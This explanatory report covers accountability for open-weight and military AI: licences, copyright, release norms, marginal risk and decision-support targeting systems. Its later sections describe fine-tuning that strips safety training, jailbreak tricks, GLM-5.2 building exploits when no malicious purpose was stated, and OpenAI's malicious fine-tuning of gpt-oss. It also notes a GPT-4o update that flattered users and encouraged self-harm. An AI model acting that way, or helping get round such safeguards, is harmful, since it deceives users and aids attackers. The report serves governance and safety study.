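# Accountability for openly released AI models and military AI

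## What does accountability require, and why are these two cases hard?

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means that someone must explain what an AI system does, submit to judgement and, if the judgement goes against them, bear a consequence. For most commercial AI, this starts with a company that runs the system on its own computers. Openly released models and military AI fit this pattern poorly. Once developers publish a model for anyone to download, they can neither see nor stop what others do with the copies. Armed forces use AI under official secrecy and have legal protections that private companies lack. Both problems arise when an armed force downloads a published model and runs it itself. Because no single regulator or developer can oversee all of this, some proposals call for a decentralised approach, in which many independent actors share the safety work.

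### Weights, open models and derivatives

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long calculation. The numbers in that calculation are the model's weights. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the intended purpose. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from an agency of the US Commerce Department, attributes a model's behaviour to the values of its weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable code and hardware can run or change the model without asking its developer.

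The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

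"Open source" is a stricter term, although people often use it for the same models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the label for AI that anyone may use for any purpose, study, modify and share. The developer must also release the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most well-known "open" models don't meet this definition, because their developers release neither the data nor the training code. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call them open-weight in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

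The term "open-weight" itself has two senses. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary, which the Open Source Initiative (2026) describes as the product of a three-month partnership. It has four labels, from "open source AI with open data" down to "weights available AI". The ministers use "open weights" only for models under an open-source licence, and put models whose licence restricts commercial use, territory or purpose in the lowest tier. Tse and colleagues count both as open-weight. This wider sense is more useful for questions of accountability, because a downloader is still able to use a model in ways its licence forbids.

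A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing another model's weights. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Others are pruning (removing some weights), quantization (storing them less precisely) and merging several models into one. NTIA points out that these methods typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. They can serve good or bad purposes. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's safety training by accident, so a modifier may release a more dangerous model without knowing it, which matters for any later judgement about fault.

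### The chain of actors

Several other parties may come between the developer and the person who reads the output. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from an April 2024 workshop, identifies model adapters, hosting services and application developers as important players that governance discussions often overlook. The chain below also includes hubs and end users.

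| Actor | What it does | What it can see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the original model and publishes its weights | Training data, safety tests, the decision to publish; little afterwards |
| Hub | Stores and distributes models, as Hugging Face and ModelScope do | Which models it lists; not the copies people already hold |
| Modifier | Makes a derivative | Its own changes, and how well it documents them |
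| Hosting service | Runs models on its computers for customers | Customer accounts and usage |
| Deployer | Builds a model into a product or service | The product's purpose, filters and user reports |
| User | Generates the output | The request, and what happens to the result |

One party can hold several of these positions. A company with a closed model often holds nearly all of them, as does a hobbyist who downloads weights to a home computer and acts as host, deployer and user. When different parties hold the positions, each knows only part of what there is to know about the system. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how others will use the models, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of the system.

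A case from March 2026 shows how quickly it can become unclear who built a model, even when the companies involved are on good terms. Cursor, a coding tool, launched a model named Composer 2 and presented it as its own, but had built it by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) cites a Cursor employee who said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining (the first and broadest phase of training). The article also reports that the origin came out only after Kimi employees examined the model. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), and explained that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch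 post had been "a miss", as quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. By Moonshot's account, nobody had broken any terms, but a customer harmed by Composer 2 in its first days would not have known all the companies to question.

Hugging Face holds more than two million models, and about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). A small number of publishers, most of them easy to identify, therefore supply a very large number of modifiers and users, many of whom are hard to identify.

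### The four conditions of accountability

The most useful definition of accountability comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which was written about the European Union, where critics complained of accountability deficits without agreeing on what accountability was. Bovens defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from fines and criminal penalties to a lost reputation. Consequences need not follow in every case, but in Bovens's view, if they aren't possible, the actor is only providing information.

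Four conditions follow from this relation, and if any of them fails, the relation fails with it.

1. There is an identifiable party, because a forum cannot question an actor it cannot name.
2. There is information about what that party did, which the forum needs in order to check the party's explanation.
3. There is a standard to judge the conduct by, such as a law, a contract or a professional rule.
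4. There is a consequence that someone can enforce.

Identifying who is responsible is hard in large organisations because so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens discusses as "the problem of many hands". A forum can deal with this by holding the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or by working out each individual's share of the responsibility. The chain of actors behind an open-weight model poses the same problem, but these actors have no common employer that could take the blame for all of them.

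Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. Transparency helps a forum but does not create one, so a developer that publishes long technical documents may still answer to nobody. Control is broader than accountability and includes orders and other ways of steering conduct in advance, whereas accountability comes after the fact. Accountability can still influence conduct beforehand, because people who expect to be judged tend to adjust their behaviour.

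A company that runs its own closed model can meet all four conditions. Suppose a customer uses the model to write fraudulent emails. The company has checked who the customer is, its logs show the requests, its usage policy forbids fraud, and it can close the account. The company is itself answerable to a court, which can order it to produce the logs, measure its conduct against the law and award damages. The company can also repair its model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which Casper and colleagues cite as an example of what a closed developer can do.

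None of this makes closed models safe. Users can write prompts that bypass their safeguards, and Tse and colleagues concede that providers see little of what customers do with the outputs. A provider may also keep poor logs or choose not to look at them. The conditions make it possible to hold someone to account, but a forum still has to do it.

### What publishing the weights removes

A few months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch. Deleting the weights from a hub does not help much either, because people who have copies can share them. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing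 protocol designed so that no one party controls distribution.

Open release reduces the information that accountability depends on. A model that runs on a private machine sends no logs to its developer, so the developer cannot detect a pattern of abuse or, as Tse and colleagues stress, trace a particular misuse back to its source. The responsible party is often hard to identify too. The victim of a fraudulent email has no easy way to learn which model wrote it, who had modified that model or who ran it. Consequences are weaker as a result, because the developer has no account to close and a court can punish only the people whom investigators find. Standards are less affected, because fraud remains a crime whatever tool the fraudster used. But there is no rule for dividing responsibility among those who develop, modify and run a model, and Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible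 when someone modifies a published model for harmful ends.

The loss is uneven, however. It is still fairly easy to hold a developer to account for publishing a model, but much harder to hold anyone to account for what happens with a copy on a private machine. The developer is usually known, as is its decision to publish, and a forum can examine its testing and its choice of training data. Publication also lets outside researchers study the model's internals and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, which closed developers rarely permit. Some use of the model can be monitored too. Large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, according to NTIA, and a hosting service that runs a model for its customers can monitor usage much as a closed developer does.

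### What military use hides

Military AI covers three different kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses data or proposes options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. Office tools draft letters, summarise documents, write software or help with supply paperwork, much as they do in a civilian ministry. The last two differ in how they are used, and may run on the same underlying model. For example, a program that summarises reports is an office tool, but it becomes a decision-support system when an officer uses its summaries to help choose a target.

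*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of the second kind in use. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target, and the system proposes aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place. The system offers one with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make the formal decision, but the software has selected much of the information they see. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators under time pressure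 tend to trust such recommendations too much. They also point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not these systems.

The first condition is usually easier to meet with military AI than with published weights, because someone in a state's military chain of command authorised the strike. Autonomous weapons may still create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because nobody foresaw or controlled the machine's behaviour. The law of armed conflict and military regulations provide a standard. Information and consequences are harder to obtain, and how hard depends on who seeks them. A superior officer can demand the logs and discipline a subordinate, but a journalist or the family of someone killed in a strike will probably never learn whether software proposed the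 target.

Outside sanctions are limited too. When Bovens wrote, most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability. Britain, France and the Netherlands allowed such liability for local bodies but not for organs of the state, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland allowed it for central government. Individual soldiers and officials can still face trial, but a prosecutor has to reconstruct each person's part from records that the armed force holds.

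Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose changes that closely match the conditions. The Pentagon would designate one accountable individual for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. It would also keep logs and readable traces of the system's reasoning, and put decision-support systems through mandatory legal review. These steps would make accountability within the chain of command more workable, but on their own they would not give an outside body any of the records.

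### Four mechanisms

Four mechanisms are meant to supply the missing conditions. Monitoring gathers evidence about who uses a model, and with what effects, after it is released or in use. Liability holds a party legally responsible for harm it caused or failed to prevent, usually by making it pay. Release norms are shared expectations about when and how developers publish weights, but they have no legal force. Licensing attaches the developer's private terms to the weights, stating what others may do with them.

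A licence in this sense differs from a permit mainly in who enforces it and when. A permit is official permission that a developer must obtain before it trains or releases a model, so a government can refuse it and stop the release before anyone has a copy. A developer can enforce a licence only after someone breaches it, and must discover the breach, find the person responsible and persuade a court. NTIA observed in 2024 that restrictions of this kind can be hard to enforce.

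## Can a licence control what is done with downloaded weights?

Developers often present their licence terms as a safeguard. When NTIA asked for comments on open models in 2024, Meta answered that its policy for Llama 2, an open-weight language model, prohibited certain high-risk uses. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) quote that answer and argue that such prohibitions may have little force in US law. To enforce one, a developer must detect the breach, have either a copyright in the weights or a contract with the user, and be able to obtain a remedy that makes enforcement worthwhile.

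### What the licences permit and forbid

| Type | Examples | What users may do | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Use, change, share and sell for any purpose | Keep the licence text and notices |
| Responsible-use (RAIL) | BigScience's licence for its BLOOM model | Use, change and share | No use for listed harmful purposes; derivatives must carry the same bans |
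| Company licence | Meta's Llama licence | Use, change and share, usually for profit too | A use policy, naming rules, a limit on company size |
| Permissive, written for models | OpenMDW | Use, change and share for any purpose | Keep the licence and notices |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) add restrictions on how a model may be used, usually about 13 in an annex, according to the think tank CEPA. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that anyone who modifies a model generally has to pass these restrictions on, so a derivative released under a licence without them conflicts with the terms of the model it is based on.

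Meta's Llama licence combines safety terms with commercial ones. The Llama 2 policy forbids, among other things, the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", such as law or medicine. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, anyone who builds a new model on Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name. According to tianpan.co (2026), companies with more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama 3 or 4 model is released cannot rely on the standard terms.

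The Linux Foundation released the OpenMDW 1.1 licence on 28 May 2026. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* presents it as the latest attempt to replace software licences that fit models badly. The first version, from 2025, put no limits on use. It granted copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so users did not have to know which applied to weights.

A developer cannot easily combine an open-source licence with a list of forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software rules out restrictions on fields of use, and EU law has its own definition. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring the user to accept anything, and that it already lists every condition on redistribution, which leaves no room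 for a separate use policy. The Chinese company Alibaba has nevertheless published such a policy for its Qwen models, most of which are under Apache 2.0, but neither the licence nor the models' description pages mention it.

Use restrictions are also fairly rare. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had a permissive licence and only 21.2% came with a use policy, so most popular models have no use restriction to enforce. Some large developers have moved away from their own terms. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek has used the MIT licence for its weights since its R1 model, according to veda.ng.

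### Does copyright protect weights?

A copyright owner can forbid copying, so they can also permit it on conditions. Someone who breaks a condition loses the permission, and any further copying is infringement. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence, which makes it a much stronger tool than a contract. US courts have enforced open-source software licences in this way, notably in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). But this works only if the developer owns a copyright in the weights, and Henderson and Lemley think weights probably don't qualify for one.

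Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, mainly because weights may lack a human author. The US Copyright Office will not register a work that a machine produced without creative input from a person. Developers choose the training data and the method, but the training process sets the individual weights. They add that the Copyright Act excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and that weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

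Copying a compiled program infringes copyright, even though nobody wrote its ones and zeros by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that programmers wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

A developer could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data, but most developers took that data from the web and don't own it. A company that made this argument would also help the authors and publishers who are suing it, because it would be telling a court that its model contains the training data. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can run the same weights with other software.

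In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) are more confident that licence conditions are binding. They regard the law on distributing models inside applications as fairly settled, because courts have enforced open-source conditions on software. This assumes that a model is legally like a program, which Henderson and Lemley dispute.

Courts have yet to resolve the disagreement. Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent on whether weights are copyrightable. It is also unclear what counts as a derivative, and no court had decided this as of September 2026. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Central Kurdish speech models, considers code that converts a model to half precision, so that each number takes up less memory. Whether this conversion creates a derivative under a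 Creative Commons licence is open to argument.

### Did the user agree to a contract?

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must click to accept. They are sceptical of "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on a website. Meta and Stability AI, a developer of image generators, require a click before a download from their official pages. But as Henderson and Lemley point out, other people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Anyone who downloads one of those copies has made no agreement with the developer.

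Swiss public universities tried a more careful arrangement in October 2026 with Apertus 1.5, a model that *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes. The weights are under Apache 2.0, but Hugging Face releases them only after recording the downloader's agreement to a use policy. This gives the project a record of the first recipients, and it can also send updates to people who deploy the model. However, Apache 2.0 allows those recipients to republish the weights without requiring the same agreement, so the record may not include anyone who gets a copy from them.

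Even a user who clicked to accept the licence may have a defence. In the US, contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge rejected claims by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts from its site. X did not own the posts, and the judge saw its claims as an attempt to use state law to control copying. A developer that owns no copyright in its weights could have its claims rejected for the same reason, although federal courts disagree about how far preemption goes.

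Henderson and Lemley themselves concede that responsible-use terms may survive in court despite this argument. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety. A court could therefore treat these terms as more than disguised copyright, and would have good policy reasons to uphold them. Bans on training a competing model are the most likely to fail, and bans on commercial use fall in between. The terms that matter most for safety therefore have the best chance in court, but only against someone who accepted them.

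### Can anyone see the breach?

Outsiders can check whether published derivatives still carry the original restrictions, although they cannot see private use. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 2,142,823 model repositories in an October 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, reported in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*.

Xu and colleagues used tags and model descriptions to reconstruct 1,033,781 links between models and the models they were made from. A program then searched the licence texts for restrictions on harmful use. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged contained such restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them. The researchers started from 1,916 original models whose licences had these restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten rounds of modification.

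The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 rounds. If it starts at 100%, the share after h rounds is roughly 2^(−h/1.31), or 59% after one round, 35% after two and 12% after four.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often public documents were sufficient to judge a model's status. They were insufficient if the model or one of its ancestors had no recognisable licence, or if the model merged others whose licences conflicted. The documents were sufficient for only 38% of direct derivatives. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth rounds, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. Xu and colleagues call seven rounds the "governance horizon", because from there on the documents are sufficient for fewer than a fifth of models. The 38% is arguably more important than the horizon, because it shows that the evidence is already inadequate for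 most first-generation derivatives.

These figures describe evidence but do not establish which restrictions are legally binding. A restriction may still bind someone who modified a model and left the restriction out, and a restriction that is clearly stated may be unenforceable.

Openness alone does not seem to explain the loss. Xu and colleagues compared Hugging Face with PyPI, a large collection of Python software. On PyPI, they started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivatives to keep the same terms. The average strictness of licences there also fell by about half after one step, but then levelled off. A possible explanation is that software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas licence information does not carry over when someone modifies a model's weights. The study measured strictness on PyPI and visibility on Hugging Face, so the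 comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it.

Xu and colleagues simulated several ways hubs could intervene. One rule made unlabelled models inherit the restrictions of their ancestors. It did not move the horizon when it reached fewer than half of the unlabelled models, because many of them have no ancestor with a known licence. Another rule required every model to declare a licence, and at 75% enforcement it moved the horizon to about 20 rounds on average. But the simulation treated models of unknown origin as restricted by default, which gives an auditor an answer without recovering what the original developer intended.

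Permissive licences require much less, but people neglect them too. Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. They checked the chains in which every part had a permissive label. Of the models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had both documents for their own code. Software developers evidently know the practice but rarely apply it to models.

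Jewitt and colleagues counted missing documents rather than false labels. Xu and colleagues have some evidence on labels, from models made by merging others. Where all the parent models they could classify had use restrictions, 4.5% of the merged models still carried a permissive licence. The share was 6.6% where only some of those parents had restrictions.

### Who can sue, and for what?

A breach of contract gives the developer a claim, but a victim of the misuse is usually not a party to the licence and has to rely on other law.

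Developers have their own reasons not to sue users who break their terms. Many developers collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that upheld a developer's terms of use might strengthen the case against its scraping. A ruling that struck the terms down would leave other developers unable to enforce similar ones. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse.

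The remedies are also weak. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and a company that gave its model away would struggle to prove one. An injunction would stop the defendant but leave every other copy in use. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices asking websites to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Anti-hacking law is little help, because the Supreme Court decided in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that people do not violate it by misusing something they may lawfully access. Some users are also beyond a US company's practical reach, such as the Chinese researchers with military ties who built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model despite Meta's ban on military use.

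Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid, instead of leaving the choice to private terms. A statute would apply to everyone, whether or not they had agreed to a licence, but someone would still have to detect misuse.

### Composer 2 and the Kimi licence

Cursor's Composer 2, launched in March 2026, is an example of how licence terms work between companies. It is built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot publishes under the MIT licence with one added clause. According to the text reproduced on the discussion page *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a company whose commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" in the product's interface. Willison (2026) traces the clause to the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025.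 The clause applies only to large companies and does not restrict what they use the model for.

Cursor was probably one of them. The Decoder reported that it had about a million daily users, which is far below the user threshold, but passing either threshold triggers the clause. The newsletter Natural 20 cited reports of 2 billion dollars in annualised revenue, or about 167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold.

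The Decoder credits Kimi employees with discovering the model's origin, while VentureBeat credits a developer known as Fynn, who intercepted requests from Cursor's software and found the model's identifier in plain text within hours. If VentureBeat is right, the discovery depended on an identifier that Cursor could easily have renamed.

Cursor employee Lee Robinson then wrote that the company was "following the license", in a post reproduced by Dataconomy. The authorised partnership with Fireworks AI may have replaced the public terms, in which case Cursor never had to display the name. A co-founder promised to credit the base model at the next launch, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5. Publicity led to an acknowledgement within days, without court action. But a missing credit is easy to spot once people know which model a product is built on, unlike misuse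 on a private machine.

### What licences achieve with large firms

Companies with customers, lawyers and a reputation to protect take licences seriously. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the licence the threshold issue for many organisations considering an open-weight model. It tells them to expect limits on commercial use, branding rules and bans on using the model to improve a competing one.

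Legal uncertainty makes such companies more careful. A company may not need permission to use the weights at all if Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, but if they are wrong, a missing licence text could leave it without permission, as Jewitt and colleagues warn. Few companies would want to be the one whose court case settles the question. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the unclear drafting of many custom licences creates a legal risk that real open-source licences do not. A cautious company may choose another model, which protects the company but does not control how others use the first model.

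Meta's threshold of 700 million users is workable for similar reasons. Very few companies are that large, Meta can easily identify them, and they have too much at stake to ignore the clause. Moonshot had a further advantage with Cursor, which was using Kimi on Fireworks AI's computers. Fireworks knew who its customer was and could have cut off the service, but no supplier can do that to someone who runs the weights at home.

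## How do developers decide whether to publish weights?

Licences give developers little control over downloaded models, so the decision to publish is their last reliable chance to prevent misuse. Developers who withhold a model's weights can still publish them later, but publication cannot be reversed. Release norms, the shared but non-binding expectations about this decision, therefore mostly concern what developers should find out before publishing.

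### Testing what a model could become

The provider of a closed model can test it as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring switched on. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model should also estimate the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights, because other people will change the model. Tests in which evaluators send the model questions and grade the answers set only a lower limit on that. For a closer estimate, evaluators have to attack the model as an adversary would, for example by fine-tuning it on harmful tasks or editing its weights.

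Two models from the Chinese developer Z.AI illustrate how much a model can gain from further training. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and every improvement came from post-training (training after the first and broadest phase). On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Z.AI wrote that its model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected".

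Another well-equipped team could in principle have trained GLM-5.2 in the same way, so tests of GLM-5.2 as published would have badly understated what its weights made possible. Few outsiders have that much data and computing power, but a team that does can publish its modified model for everyone else to use.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, describes broad agreement that this is the right measure for judging openness. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, publishing it adds little risk. Marginal risk can be negative, because defenders use open models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the leading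 US models had refused to help.

The result depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, tested closed US models without the filters that surround the public versions, in order to measure their full ability. An open model and a closed model with the same score may therefore give a criminal very different amounts of help, because the criminal can remove the safeguards only from the open one.

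Price also matters, because an open model that adds no new ability can still make attacks cheaper to repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One long simulated attack cost roughly 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, and an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, an open model that got about as far.

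The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than the previous model did. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely (1.1 to the tenth power). Tse and colleagues accept this point and ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend should change their release threshold. But each developer decides only about its own models, and nobody is responsible for the total. Measuring every release against the risk at a fixed date would show the growth, but it would also attribute to the latest developer risk that earlier ones created.

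### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is an attempt to turn these ideas into a procedure. It has four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. The possible misusers range from ordinary people with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like a developer's.
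- Enabling capability: what the model can do without safeguards, including after others have trained it further.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through secure computer networks or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. The same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a less prepared one. This makes the decision difficult for developers, because published weights become available in every country at once, including the least prepared.

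Thresholds are lower for open-weight models than for closed ones because a closed provider can still screen and ban users after release, whereas published weights are available at once to all kinds of people who might misuse them. A level of hacking ability that is tolerable behind an API may therefore be too dangerous to publish. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds could rise later if users of open models become good at finding and fixing threats.

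The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from derivatives without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hubs take further measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer an API while assessing the weights |
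| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

If a developer discovers only after publishing the weights that a model belongs in the red zone, the developer has to rely on others to limit the damage.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Staged release widens access step by step, which gives the developer and defenders time to find problems. But if the last step is to publish the weights, the developer loses most of the controls that made the risk tolerable. Staging can justify full publication only if something has changed in the meantime, such as a repaired fault or better defences.

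The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while models well below them need only light measures. This follows from marginal risk, but it means that a model of a given ability needs less scrutiny once closed models have overtaken it. The red lines, which Tse and colleagues took from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, are meant to set a limit that does not change as closed models improve.

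Z.AI has a commercial interest in these rules. Three of the eight contributors work there, and the framework presents the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI systems, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. It has no formula for assigning models to zones, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that a developer had chosen the wrong one. Still, accepting lower thresholds for its own products is a concession by a developer, and the framework gives an unusually frank account of how weak current safeguards are.

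### How durable are built-in safeguards?

Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The remaining safeguards are in the weights, mainly safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Tse and colleagues add that attackers can prompt the safety-trained model to write these examples for them.

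CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show another weakness. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it never refused when they asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. The tests also understate how easily people can misuse the model, because CAISI left the safety training intact, while anyone who has the weights can edit them to remove the refusals.

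Developers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. "Unlearning" methods are meant to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, but often they only hide it. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. Other methods aim to make harmful fine-tuning almost as expensive as training a new model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* mentions two common criticisms of such approaches: they weaken useful abilities, and people can still get around them.

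Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better than adding safeguards after training, because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. When they then tried to teach the finished models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. This was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not reduce unrelated abilities.

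Filtering has limits too. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into a request or that it finds with a search tool. The filtered models were also much smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so they can't always tell what to remove. This is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for biology, because the skills for attacking software overlap with those for writing and repairing it. More recently, researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could withhold at release, but so far only on a small scale.

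### OpenAI's gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Wallace and colleagues describe this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

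The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with other open and closed models. It performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High", the level of danger at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not greatly advance the frontier. The researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

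OpenAI's tests addressed the right question, because they measured what others could turn the model into. The conclusion was about how much risk the release would add, so it depended on what other developers had already released by August 2025. It also assumed that OpenAI's attack on the model was about as good as any that outsiders would attempt. This was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any outsider, but training methods have improved since and the weights are still available.

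### Z.AI's GLM-5.3

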